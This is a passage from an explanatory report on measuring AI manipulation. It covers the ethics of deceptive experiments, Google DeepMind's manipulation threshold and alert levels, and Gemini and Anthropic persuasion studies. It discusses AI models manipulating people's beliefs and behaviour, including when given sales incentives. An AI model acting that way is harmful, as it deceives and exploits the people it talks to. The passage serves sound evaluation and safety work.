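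Surveying participants again later conflicts with the duty to tell them they were deceived. If researchers explain the hidden goal on the first day, the later survey measures the combined effect of the conversation and the explanation. If they wait a month to explain it, they knowingly leave participants with beliefs that may be false. In the alarm experiment, researchers can largely avoid this conflict by using a true burglary rate, telling participants from the start that the messages are advertisements, and selling them nothing. Researchers who need to deceive participants can explain everything on the first day and use the later survey to check that no false beliefs remain.

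Ethical limits also affect what researchers can learn. A review committee chaired by independent academics supervised the Gemini study. Shen and colleagues got approval from an ethics board, told participants about the hidden incentives at the end, and avoided illegal or extreme topics. They acknowledge that their results may therefore underestimate manipulation in more serious situations.

Studies of fear need extra care because even an accurate scene can distress someone. Before people agree to take part, researchers should tell them that they may read about a burglary and that they can stop without losing their pay. Researchers could exclude anyone who has recently had a break-in, but those readers may be the most affected, so the study would underestimate the effect on them. Researchers could use a small pilot to find the mildest scene that clearly changes perceived threat, so that the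 main sample reads nothing more distressing. Afterwards, they should show every participant the true risk of burglary in an easily understood form.

### How developers use these tests

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, from April 2026, still describes the threshold as exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

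This threshold concerns what a model can do to people, so a high rate of manipulative cues would not be enough to reach it. A model with few detectable cues could still reach it by changing beliefs in some other way. Google also classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, which makes the explicit steering condition especially relevant. The other condition is closer to a business giving a model a sales target without asking it to manipulate anyone.

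Google sets "alert thresholds" below the main threshold to warn that a model may reach the main one before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, the company analyses the risk and prepares a response, which may be new safeguards, or an adjusted alert level if the model is still far from the main threshold. A model that reaches the main threshold needs a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before external release.

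The framework has no threshold for what counts as a substantial change in belief. An odds ratio alone can't settle this because it depends on the comparison group, as the finance and health results show. Developers would also have to estimate how many people would have such conversations and how much a changed decision would harm them.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas. The study by Akbulut and colleagues explains how Google obtained its manipulation results for that model. The manipulation chapter in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers how manipulation could cause harm, an assessment against the threshold, and independent external testing.

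Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents. In a 2024 Anthropic study of persuasion, Durmus and colleagues found that the company's most advanced models were approaching human persuasiveness on emerging policy topics. Such results are hard to compare with Google's because persuasion tests include honest argument and may use a different comparison group.

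King cautions that behaviour in the Gemini 3 Pro experiments may not predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Google has released the study materials so others can repeat the work with different models and participants. The company is also looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs, and plans to study audio, video, images and models that can take actions. A spoken version of the alarm message could frighten listeners through tone of voice or the sound of a door, neither of which would appear in a transcript.
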